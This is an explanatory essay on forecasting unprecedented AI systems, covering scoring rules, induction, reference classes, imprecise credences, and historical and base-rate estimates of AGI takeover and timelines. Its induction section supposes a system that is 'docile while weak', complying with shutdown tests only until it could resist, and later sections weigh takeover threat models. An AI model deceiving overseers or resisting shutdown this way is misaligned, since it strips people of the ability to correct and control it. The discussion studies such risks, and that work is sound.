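# Forecasting AI systems far beyond any yet observed: reference classes and imprecise credences

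## What a probability about an unobserved kind of AI system rests on

Many probability forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems much like those already in use, and forecasters can draw on records of how such systems behave. Others concern systems far more capable than any that exist, for which there are no records. Long before AI researchers faced this problem, philosophers and statisticians worked on the general question of how to assign a probability to a kind of case that nobody has observed.

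An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. Nobody can estimate this way the chance that an AI system far more capable than any in use today would try to take power, meaning control over money, computers or institutions against the wishes of the people responsible for it. There have been no such systems and so no attempts by them, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Anyone who gives a probability has to rely on an assumption that connects the systems people have observed with the ones they haven't.

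### Credences, and how to grade them

Such a probability is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A credence given by a single number is called a precise credence. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni describes credences as the weights people give to possibilities according to how plausible they find them, and then use to decide what to do. He distinguishes credences from betting odds. The odds someone would accept are already a decision, and the credence is part of the reason for it.

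One test of a forecaster's credences is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked this for 85 forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau. The forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. It rained about half the time when they put the chance of rain at 0.8 or higher, and 7% of the time when they put it below 0.2.

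Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative, though. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated over the long run but knows nothing about tomorrow in particular. This is why people are interested in scoring rules, which grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines the two that forecasting websites use most visibly. Write p for the forecast, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are penalties, so lower is better. Both are also *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster minimises the penalty she expects only by reporting her real credence.

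Suppose that a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 that some AI system will pass a certain test this year. She could report that number, or hedge towards the middle, or exaggerate. With natural logarithms, the penalties come out like this:

| What she reports | Brier penalty if it passes | Brier penalty if it fails | Brier penalty she expects | Logarithmic penalty she expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
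| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | infinite |

Honest reporting scores better in both of the last two columns. The infinite entry comes from the one-in-five chance that the system fails after she has called success certain. Under the logarithmic rule, no later success can make up for that mistake.

The score also gives credit for telling one occasion from another. In Brier's worked example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19, while someone who had repeated the true overall frequency of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier's original version adds the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.)

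None of this helps much with the takeover question. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an attempt at 0.01 and 0.001. If no attempt comes, their Brier penalties are 0.0001 and 0.000001, a negligible difference, although one forecaster thought an attempt ten times as likely as the other did. If an attempt does come, both score badly. The Brier score then barely separates them (0.98 against 0.998), while the logarithmic score separates them clearly (4.6 against 6.9). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Forecasts about takeover can be scored on at most a handful of outcomes, which arrive too late to be useful.

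People can grade a forecaster on other questions and then trust her on unobserved kinds of AI system, but they need an argument that her accuracy will transfer. DiGiovanni grants that superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, do much better than chance in that field. But there is no direct evidence of their calibration about the far future, and he thinks it is unclear how much of their skill carries over. Assuming that it does means generalizing from questions that have been answered to a different kind of question.

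### When a sample supports a forecast

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) begins with two inductions of the same form. In the first, some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. In the second, some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists accept inferences like the first from a few samples. The second is poor because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and the next lump may be a different mixture. More samples from the same candle wouldn't solve this problem. A sample supports a forecast about a new case only if the two are alike in the respect that matters, which here is the material's composition.

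The observations themselves don't settle which respect that is, as Nelson Goodman showed in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", defined in terms of a future time t. A thing examined before t is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined before t and found green is therefore also grue, so the observations that support "all emeralds are green" equally support "all emeralds are grue". But the first generalisation implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Goodman added that, with other invented words, the same observations would equally support any prediction at all.

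The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but that is not a logical reason to reject the word, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman's own solution was to look at usage. People have made many successful and unsuccessful predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses have the same record, Goodman favours the one that uses the better entrenched word.

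The same trick works on AI systems. Suppose every system tested so far has let its operators switch it off. Call a system *docile* if it always lets them, and *docile while weak* if it lets them as long as it would lose a struggle but resists once it would win. A system that would lose behaves the same way under either description, so a thousand clean tests on such systems favour neither. Entrenchment favours "docile", but the history of the English language seems a strange basis for the forecast. Nobody knows of any reason for emeralds to change colour at t, but a system with aims of its own might be docile only while weak, for the obvious reason that it would gain nothing by resisting and losing.

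Norton gives up the search for a general rule of induction, a position he sums up as "All induction is local". He argues that no template of the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's" works for every subject, and that no repair can make it do so, because any repair that works brings in particular facts about the subject. The bismuth inference is good because samples of a chemical element generally agree in their physical properties. In Norton's terms, that fact licenses the inference. No such fact licenses the inference about wax.

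A small sample can strongly support a general claim. Marie Curie had separated a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride when she wrote in 1903 that its crystals look exactly like those of barium chloride, and chemists immediately accepted this as true of radium chloride in general. Norton (2019), in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, uses the episode to show that the strength of an inference depends little on its form. The statement "some samples of radium chloride are in Paris" has the same form but supports no generalisation. Curie's inference was strong because chemists already knew that a given substance generally has a characteristic crystal form. Norton also considers the inference from snowy past winters to snowy future ones, which is good in a stable climate and bad in a warming one, though the record of past winters may look the same in both.

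Norton also answers Goodman directly. In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New...* (2003), he argues that the riddle depends on a perfect symmetry between "green" and "grue", and that in ordinary circumstances some facts break this symmetry. Someone who knows how emeralds get their colour has grounds for expecting the next one to be green, whichever of the two words she grew up using.

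An AI forecaster should be able to name the fact her forecast depends on. For example, a given training method might produce the same aims in large systems as in small ones. If it does, shutdown tests on today's systems are good evidence about their successors. If aims shift as systems become able to do more without being caught or stopped, the tests are weak evidence. Norton holds that an induction is good or bad depending on the facts, whether or not the person making it knows them. This view is little help to someone deciding how far to rely on an induction, but it replaces a vague worry about novelty with a question researchers can investigate.

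*The Facts of the Matter*, a discussion of Norton's proposal, objects that the main disputes between theories of induction are about standards and aims, and that no amount of information about a subject such as bismuth will resolve a disagreement over how much risk of error to accept. This seems right as far as it goes, and two people who agree on every fact about AI training could still disagree about takeover because they accept different risks of error. Richard Dawid raised another objection, describing a case in which some inductions look reasonable although no local fact supports them. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, defends Norton by replying that a fact about counting does support them, namely that most large samples from a population come close to the proportions in that population. Even if Peden is right, forecasters of advanced AI can't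 use this reply, because today's systems all come from the weak end of the range of systems that people will ever build.

### One case, many classes

A forecaster who gives up on theory may look for a base rate, the frequency of the outcome among similar cases. She then needs a reference class, the group of past cases whose frequencies she will use. As an invented example, suppose Maria is 60, smokes, and swims every morning. Her insurer's records show that 2% of 60-year-old smokers die within the year, compared with 0.4% of 60-year-olds who swim daily. Maria belongs to both groups, and the records don't show which rate to use for her.

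The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866): every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science who defined probability through frequencies, later gave the standard advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Maria, that would be 60-year-old smokers who swim daily. The insurer has twelve of them on file, and none has died. A death rate of zero is absurd, so the class is too narrow for reliable statistics. This leaves two wider classes that give different answers. Narrowing further makes the problem worse, because the narrowest class contains only Maria, and its death rate will be either 0% or 100%.

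Philosophers usually treated this as a problem for people like Reichenbach. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects many other accounts of probability. Someone who thinks of probability as a physical tendency has to decide which features of the situation the tendency belongs to. Someone who thinks of it as a degree of support has to decide which evidence counts and how to describe it. Some accounts, which Hájek calls "no-theory" theories, avoid the problem. One is the view that any credences are acceptable if they obey the laws of probability. On that view nobody has to choose a class for Maria, but 0.004 and 0.9 are equally acceptable answers, and it is unclear why either number should guide a decision.

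He then splits the problem into two questions. The first is which class gives Maria's *real* probability of dying. Hájek answers that she has no such probability, because probability is always relative to a condition, and the probability of dying given that one smokes doesn't conflict with the probability given that one swims. The second is which of these conditional probabilities Maria should act on. Hájek concedes that this question remains, and forecasters must still answer it.

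An AI system far beyond today's would be a new technology, a product that a company had tested before release, and a newcomer more able than those already in charge. Each description picks out a class of past cases with its own frequency of disaster. No past case belongs to all three classes, whereas the overlap of the classes in Maria's case contained twelve people.

When no reference class is available, some people use the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when no reason favours one of them. The probabilities it assigns depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

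### Wide is not the same as imprecise

People who are unsure of a probability often give a range instead, such as "somewhere between 10% and 70%". Such a range can mean two different things, and discussions of AI risk often confuse the two.

Suppose Anna thinks that advanced AI systems have some underlying tendency to try for power, but she doesn't know how strong it is and spreads her belief evenly over every value from 0.1 to 0.7. Although this distribution is wide, the laws of probability give her a precise credence of 0.4, the average of those values, that the next such system will make an attempt. Someone sure that the tendency was 0.4 would have the same credence before either sees another attempt. The width of Anna's distribution describes her ignorance of the tendency and affects how she will learn, so one observed attempt would move her a good deal further than it would move the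 other person.

Ben also says "10% to 70%", and he means that no number in that range states his belief better than any other. He doesn't spread weight over the range, so there is no average to take. He has an imprecise credence, which is a credence given by a set or interval of numbers. In the usual model, a set of probability distributions, called his representor, stands for his beliefs, and he counts one event as more likely than another only if it is more likely under every distribution in the set.

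Anna and Ben differ in how they compare the probability of an attempt to take power with that of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 40 of the 100 balls are red. Anna finds the two equally likely, and if one red ball is added, she finds red slightly more likely. Ben judges neither more likely, but he doesn't judge them equal either, and the extra ball doesn't change his view. If 80 of the 100 balls are red, he agrees that red is more likely. DiGiovanni calls Ben's lack of response to small changes "insensitivity to mild sweetening" and treats it as a practical sign of an imprecise credence.

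DiGiovanni also lists several things that people mistake for an imprecise credence. One forecaster believes 40% but reports "35% to 45%" because she doesn't much trust the figure. Another expects to settle on one number after more thought and gives a range for where it will land. Both hold precise credences, or expect to. An imprecise credence, as DiGiovanni describes it, involves suspending judgement about the comparison itself, and more thinking may never end that suspension. Whether anyone ought to have such credences is a separate dispute, which requires first distinguishing "imprecise" from "wide".

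### Capabilities, aims and outcomes

What a forecast predicts also matters. Some forecasts concern what AI systems will be able to do, such as finishing a month-long software project without help. Others concern what the systems will aim at, including whether they would try to take power. Still others concern what happens to the world, such as whether people permanently lose control of it. A system might be able to run a company without aiming to steal from it, or it might try to steal and get caught. A high credence in a capability is therefore not a high credence in a catastrophe, though people often present it as one.

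The evidence also differs between capabilities, aims and outcomes. For capabilities, researchers have test results from many systems over many years, and the doubt is mostly about whether the pattern in them will continue. Aims are harder to assess because researchers have to infer them from behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit two very different sets of aims, as the example of the docile system shows. Outcomes depend on capabilities, aims and many other things, including what governments do, how good the security is, and whether other AI systems help or hinder. The evidence about outcomes comes mainly from events that involved no AI.

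"Unprecedented" is a matter of degree in all three. A slightly larger system, built by the same company with the same method as the last one, is new in roughly the way that another sample of bismuth is new. A system ten times beyond the tested range requires a bolder extrapolation, though still along a line that somebody has measured. A system that could defeat the people trying to switch it off differs from every system that could not, in the same respect that the forecast is about. Something new can still be predictable. Radium chloride was entirely new in 1903, and a few crystals were enough for Curie to generalize about it. A system can also be more familiar in some ways than in others. Engineers could probably make a decent estimate of how much electricity a vastly more capable AI system would need, because it would still run on chips, which they understand well. There is no comparable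 body of knowledge for predicting how it would treat people it could overpower.

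## Estimating takeover risk from historical comparisons

When an event belongs to many reference classes, a forecaster can use them all instead of choosing one. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. It averages dozens of historical frequencies to estimate how likely such a system is to cause human extinction and what share of the resources now available to humans it would come to control. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and offers the results as priors, starting points that people should adjust once they consider other arguments.

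### What he counted

Freitas-Groff gives most weight to the arrival of a species much more intelligent than its neighbours. Half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) and 67% of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) died out shortly after humans arrived. He also uses the roughly 16% of today's mammal species that may disappear within a century, and the damage invasive mammals do on islands, where each newly introduced predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

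The reference class with the next most weight consists of threats that people have seriously proposed as causes of human extinction and whose odds have been calculated. They include asteroids, supernovae, nuclear war and biological attacks. The largest figure is for biological terrorism, about 1 in 90,000 per year, extrapolated from the death tolls of smaller attacks.

He also searched a list of historic inventions for those that might have looked like extinction threats when they were new. None caused extinction, so he used a formula for events that have never happened, which gives a chance of 1/(2 + 2n) after n inventions without an extinction. The estimate is 5% if he groups the inventions into nine broad categories and 0.6% if he counts 81 separate inventions.

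He gives the remaining classes little weight. For product defects, he used American recalls of cars and meat and withdrawals of drugs, with results from 58.5% (car models recalled within fifty years) down to about 2 in 10 billion (deaths from recalled meat). For today's AI systems, he fitted curves to a database of reported incidents and extrapolated to an incident that kills eight billion people. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he says these extrapolations deserve great scepticism. The last class, governments and companies, is relevant only to the control of resources. Both combine many minds into something arguably more capable than one person, and they control a lot of resources. US government spending, for instance, is 44% of GDP.

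His fifty-year figures come out like this:

| Class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | AI control, arithmetic mean | AI control, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| Proposed extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | | |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% | 14% | 9.2% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.065% | | |
| Today's AI systems | 0.072% | 0.14% | 31% | 56% |
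| Governments and companies | | | 20% | 29% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.8% | 0.032% | 16% | 26% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the figures instead of adding them, so small values affect it far more. Freitas-Groff applied it to odds, p/(1 − p), and replaced any zeros, because a single zero would make the product zero.

His main estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% and 4%. For AGI control over current human resources, his estimate is between 5% and 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. Both pairs of means match the bottom row of the table. The extinction means differ because he averages the same figures in two ways.

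### Where the extremes come from

Freitas-Groff doesn't say which of his rows set the ends of the extinction range, but the upper end is probably the 16.8% (about 1 in 6) he gets from megafauna extinctions. He divides the 67% of megafauna genera that died out by four, because there are four living genera of great apes and, as far as he knows, only the human one has caused extinctions. Dividing by all 72 primate genera instead gives 0.9%, and counting only humans leaves the figure at 67%. The three calculations use the same fossil data and differ only in which animals he treats as relatively superintelligent.

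The division is doubtful because it treats the harmlessness of gorillas as evidence about a system more capable than any human. Freitas-Groff quotes a remark by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written on AI risk, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Perhaps extra intelligence endangers other species only above some threshold. In that case, the relevant figure is the one for humans alone, which comes from a sample of one. Freitas-Groff concedes that humans, the exceptional case, are also the most intelligent species, so superintelligent AI might be more dangerous to us than we were to other animals.

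There are also reasons to think 67% is too high. Humans are not typical of large animals, since eight billion people around the world would be harder to wipe out than a slow-breeding species that people hunted for food. The rate also varied with circumstances. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. In the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested a closer comparison, the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff had looked into it and thought that perhaps one of about eighteen, the Neanderthals, had died out because of us. He left the comparison out because the record was too unclear and climate change may explain most of the extinctions.

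The low end comes from the proposed extinction threats, whose mean of 0.0054% is about 1 in 18,500. Most of these threats, such as asteroids, have no aims, and Freitas-Groff expects the class to understate the danger from a system that could seek out survivors. The estimate also depends on the choice of outcome. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses a looser one than extinction and finds eleven events that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade. A forecaster can calculate a frequency from these events, but human extinction has never happened, so any estimate of its probability involves some extrapolation.

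Suppose a forecaster keeps only two reference classes, newly dominant species at 6.69% and proposed extinction threats at 0.0054%, and weights them equally. The arithmetic mean is 0.5 × 6.69% + 0.5 × 0.0054%, or about 3.3%. For the geometric mean, she converts both probabilities to odds, 0.0717 and 0.000054, multiplies them and takes the square root. This gives odds of 0.00197, or a probability of about 0.20%.

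| Weight on species | Weight on proposed threats | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.67% | 0.011% |

The figure for proposed threats is so small that the arithmetic mean is almost equal to 6.69% times the weight on species. Lowering that weight from 90% to 10% divides the arithmetic mean by nine and the geometric mean by about 300. No historical record shows which weights to use.

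However, if the weights are the forecaster's credences about which reference class gives the right chance, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. Freitas-Groff supports the geometric mean by citing an article about pooling forecasts, which is a different problem. On this reading, the arithmetic mean of 4% summarises his inputs better than the geometric mean of 0.03%.

The control figures are harder to interpret because they cover much more than AI systems taking power. Freitas-Groff explained in the forum discussion that his range of 5% to 60% is an estimate of how much of the value of civilisation's future will depend on what AI systems do. AI systems that ran half the economy exactly as people told them to would count in full towards that share. His rough guess for the loss of human autonomy was 10% of the future.

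The 26% also looks like a slip, because a fifty-year figure should lie between his corresponding geometric means of 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for all time. Weighting the table's four fifty-year geometric means equally gives about 5%, and giving species the most weight, as he intended, would give less.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Psychologists call this method the outside view. It means predicting from the statistics of similar cases and ignoring the details of your own, whereas the inside view is a prediction based on those details. The outside view has a good record in everyday planning. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who just named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, and they would have predicted better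 by asking when they had finished the previous year.

In June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson took an outside view of advanced AI, classing it with the rare transitions after which growth became much faster. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, lists Hanson's data. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860. The industrial economy now doubles in about 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a next stage with a doubling time of a week or two. He expected people to insist that this transition would be an exception, as they had of the dotcom economy, and advised treating such claims warily. The choice of class matters for takeover risk because farming and industry spread through whole economies. If AI does the same, no single system will leap ahead of everyone else.

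Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, expected one system to leap ahead. His first answer, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), includes a mock dialogue in which Plato argues that death must lead back to life because sleep leads back to waking. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out for good. Yudkowsky argues that last year's shopping predicts this year's because much the same process produces both, but it doesn't predict how long a textbook will take to write. When the processes differ internally, people can argue forever about which resemblance matters, and he takes the existence of several rival reference classes as a sign that the method has stopped working. He adds that engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon with no earlier landings to count, by working from detailed knowledge of the parts.

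In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson (2008) replied that he had never claimed his outside view was the only one or the best one. He added that inside and outside views are usually about equally valuable.

Yudkowsky named the problem "reference class tennis" in a 2010 essay. One participant in the debate had classed the arrival of superintelligence with beliefs in a coming new world, which supposedly have a success rate of 0%, and Hanson had classed it with farming. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, two cases in which anyone who expected things to go on as before would have been badly wrong. But he preferred to reason about causes instead, and to accept weak, vague predictions. He argued that an outside view works when the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, and he didn't think self-improving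 AI belonged to the same population as agriculture.

Hanson answered in the comments that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too, and that anyone who uses them should show how well they have worked in other predictions. This is a fair demand. Norton asks for a fact that makes old cases informative about the new one. Yudkowsky's barrel is close to that, and Yudkowsky is right that nobody has supplied such a fact connecting farming with AI. But his causal reasoning also generalises from past cases. The engineers could trust their calculations because they had tested the parts, whereas nobody had tested a theory of self-improving AI.

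Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, recommended dropping the term "outside view" and naming the specific method instead. People were using the term for reference classes, but also for extending trends, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, trusting the majority, and dismissing whatever sounds weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, though all of them benefited from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting. He also objected to the claim that people must use the outside view on AI because nobody has seen such a system. He thought this was backwards, since the method would work much better if there had been many such systems. One reviewer thought dropping the term went too far, because the distinction between looking for patterns and looking at mechanisms is useful even if people often misuse the words.

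Kokotajlo's list of replacements includes "analogy", which he describes as a reference class with lower standards: the sample can be small and the similarity weak. Freitas-Groff's paper uses both. The car recalls are a reference class, with plenty of cases but hardly any resemblance to AI takeover. The extinction of the megafauna is an analogy. Many species died out, but only one intelligent species arrived, so the extinction is a single case if used as evidence of what such an arrival does. Freitas-Groff is making a judgement about causes when he gives the analogy more weight because it resembles AI takeover.

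### "But AI is different"

AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, complains that people who think the risk is high dismiss every comparison. If someone points out that states have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they reply that superintelligence is more capable and more alien. If someone points out that AI progress depends on building more computing hardware, they reply that a clever enough system will find a way around that. AgentMa describes three habits: placing superintelligence outside every sample, assuming that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and finding a new difference whenever the argument needs one. No observation can then count against the premise, and AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same evidence give credences as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5. The essay adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery,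 so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

A reader called Vivek S replied that history can't answer some of the questions. He argued that although electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, nobody should conclude that AI won't, because there is a much clearer way for AI to do it. He thought past technologies were a good guide to how fast AI would spread through the economy, but saw no good alternative to conceptual argument on human disempowerment. Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, replied under the Substack version of *But AI is Different* that AgentMa's point applies equally to sceptics. If nobody can reliably say how an unprecedented system will differ from past cases, nobody can reliably say that it will resemble them either. Luci concluded that people should be very uncertain and therefore cautious, although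 whether uncertainty justifies caution also depends on the downsides of caution.

AgentMa is right that "AI is different" explains nothing until somebody says how. But people can test a claim about a specific difference, such as that AI will behave differently once it can't be switched off. The charge that people worried about AI reject all comparisons is also inaccurate. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with historical precedents. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares our future position with that of gorillas today. In Freitas-Groff's tables, the highest extinction figures come from this kind of comparison, so forbidding people to exempt AI from historical comparisons wouldn't by itself lower the estimates.

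Sceptics can use the same animal comparisons. *What Would Power-Seeking, Misaligned AGI Actually Do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often settle into cooperating with or avoiding each other, and that even an AGI with the wrong goals would probably do the same with us. The argument concerns cases where both sides are powerful, so it doesn't cover the mammoths. Whether it applies to us depends on how much power we still have when such a system arrives.

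### Which credences the comparisons rule out

The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 covers a factor of almost 1,700, but Freitas-Groff still finds the comparisons informative. He accepts that there is plenty of room for reference class tennis, but thinks people can at least see which classes someone needs to reach a high or a low number. In his view, single-digit and low double-digit percentages fit the record well, and most classes don't support a chance of extinction above one half.

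His main evidence against very high risk estimates is the history of inventions. If each of the nine categories of threatening invention had carried a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving all nine. Our survival is good evidence that those inventions were, on average, less dangerous than that. It is evidence about superhuman AI only if AI is about as dangerous as they were, and people disagree about whether it is.

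The comparisons still constrain a forecaster who gives them some weight. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. The species class alone gives 6.69%, so her credence that this class is the right guide must be below 1 in 67,000, or below about 1 in 5,000 if she uses the lower figure of 0.52%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure the comparison is worthless.

If she instead wants to say 90%, and the comparisons together give 4%, she can have at most about a 10% credence that they are the right guide, even if she is certain of extinction if they are not. That is a strong commitment, but some people hold it. Yudkowsky gives historical comparisons very little weight and relies on arguments about how such systems would work. If those arguments are good, a frequency of 4% among past cases does little to weaken them.

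So the spread counts heavily against tiny credences and only mildly against very high ones. A forecaster who rejects every historical comparison still needs some other reason to be nearly certain that nothing will go wrong. Freitas-Groff said in the forum discussion that his final credences were higher than the priors in his paper.

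## Turning decades without success into a probability

Freitas-Groff's figures for past inventions came from a formula that converts a run of non-events into a probability. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a more flexible version of that formula to estimate the chance that somebody builds AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His data stop in 2020, and people who forecast AGI's arrival today have far more evidence. The method still matters because people reason the same way, usually without writing it down, when they argue from a long record of harmless AI systems.

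Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI research as a field. Each year she learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. He asks what credence it would be reasonable for her to have in 2021 that someone will build AGI by 2036.

### Laplace's rule of succession

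The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace similarly asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives a probability of 100%, which is far too confident after, say, three days.

We can apply Laplace's answer to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance q of success. His approach spreads belief evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1, as the principle of indifference recommends. For a given q, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of q, this is 1/(n + 1), and for n + 1 failures it is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the probability that a run of n failures continues. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2), a result known as the rule of succession.

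The years from 1957 to 2020 count as 64 failed trials, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson also gets 20%, although his printed product includes an extra year, ending at 81/82.

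Davidson rejects the result because of what Laplace's rule implies about 1956. The rule gives AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. If the trials are months instead of years, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Anyone in 1956 who knew that ambitious research projects usually take a long time should have given a much lower probability. Davidson also gives the example of a new building that has been standing for a month. The rule gives it roughly an even chance of coming down within another month, but everybody knows that most buildings last longer.

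### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson keeps the unknown constant chance q but begins with more belief in small values of it. Let p be the chance assigned to the first trial. In the version he mostly uses, the weight on each value of q is proportional to (1 − q) raised to the power 1/p − 2, and the average value of q is then p. (With p = 1/2 the power is zero, which gives Laplace's even spread.) Each failure multiplies the weights by another factor of 1 − q, which has the same effect as adding 1 to 1/p. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

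1/(1/p + n).

After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(1/p + n + m − 1), by the same cancellation as before. After 64 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 16 years is therefore 16/(1/p + 79).

| Chance assigned to the first trial | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI in 1957–1972, before any failures |
|---|---|---|
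| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 14% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 94% |

The middle column agrees with Davidson's figures. Comparing it with the last column shows that the 64 failures barely changed the forecast of anyone who started out sceptical. Someone who initially gave each year a 1 in 1,000 chance already expected failure, whereas someone who started with Laplace's even odds had to lower her estimate a lot. The record rules out high answers, since no value of p gives more than 20%, but it can't justify a very low one. A person who says "they've been trying for ages, so it won't happen soon" and means 1% is relying mainly on how hard she thought the problem was to begin with.

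Davidson's full formula, 1/(1/p + n/v), also has an adjustable number v, which represents how strongly the forecaster holds her starting view. The calculations above use v = 1. If p is 1/100, fifty failures lower the chance for the next year to 1/600 when v is 0.1, but only to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson finds both changes unreasonable and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. Freitas-Groff's formula for inventions, 1/(2 + 2n), is Davidson's formula with p and v both equal to 1/2.

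### Choosing the chance for the first trial

Because p matters so much, Davidson looks for reference classes that could limit it. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists eleven past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allows for the failures this list leaves out. On a cautious reading, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within a century of effort, so p is about 1/300. On an optimistic reading, p is 1/50. He thinks anything below 1/3000 is too low.

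Other reference classes give upper bounds on p. If history contains two developments that transformed work and society as much as AGI would, p should be below about 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies, and a high p for each would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade, so he caps p at 1/100. The best data concern well-known mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 each year. He considers this class the least informative, because proving a conjecture probably isn't much like building AGI.

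Davidson settles on a range for p from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure, and calls all these arguments fairly weak. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time between first imagining a technology and building it, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson says he isn't sure what values these would give. A class of ancient ambitions would presumably make p very small, and at p = 1/3000 the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 0.52%. The estimate therefore still depends on the choice of reference class, because that choice affects p.

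### Starting dates and units

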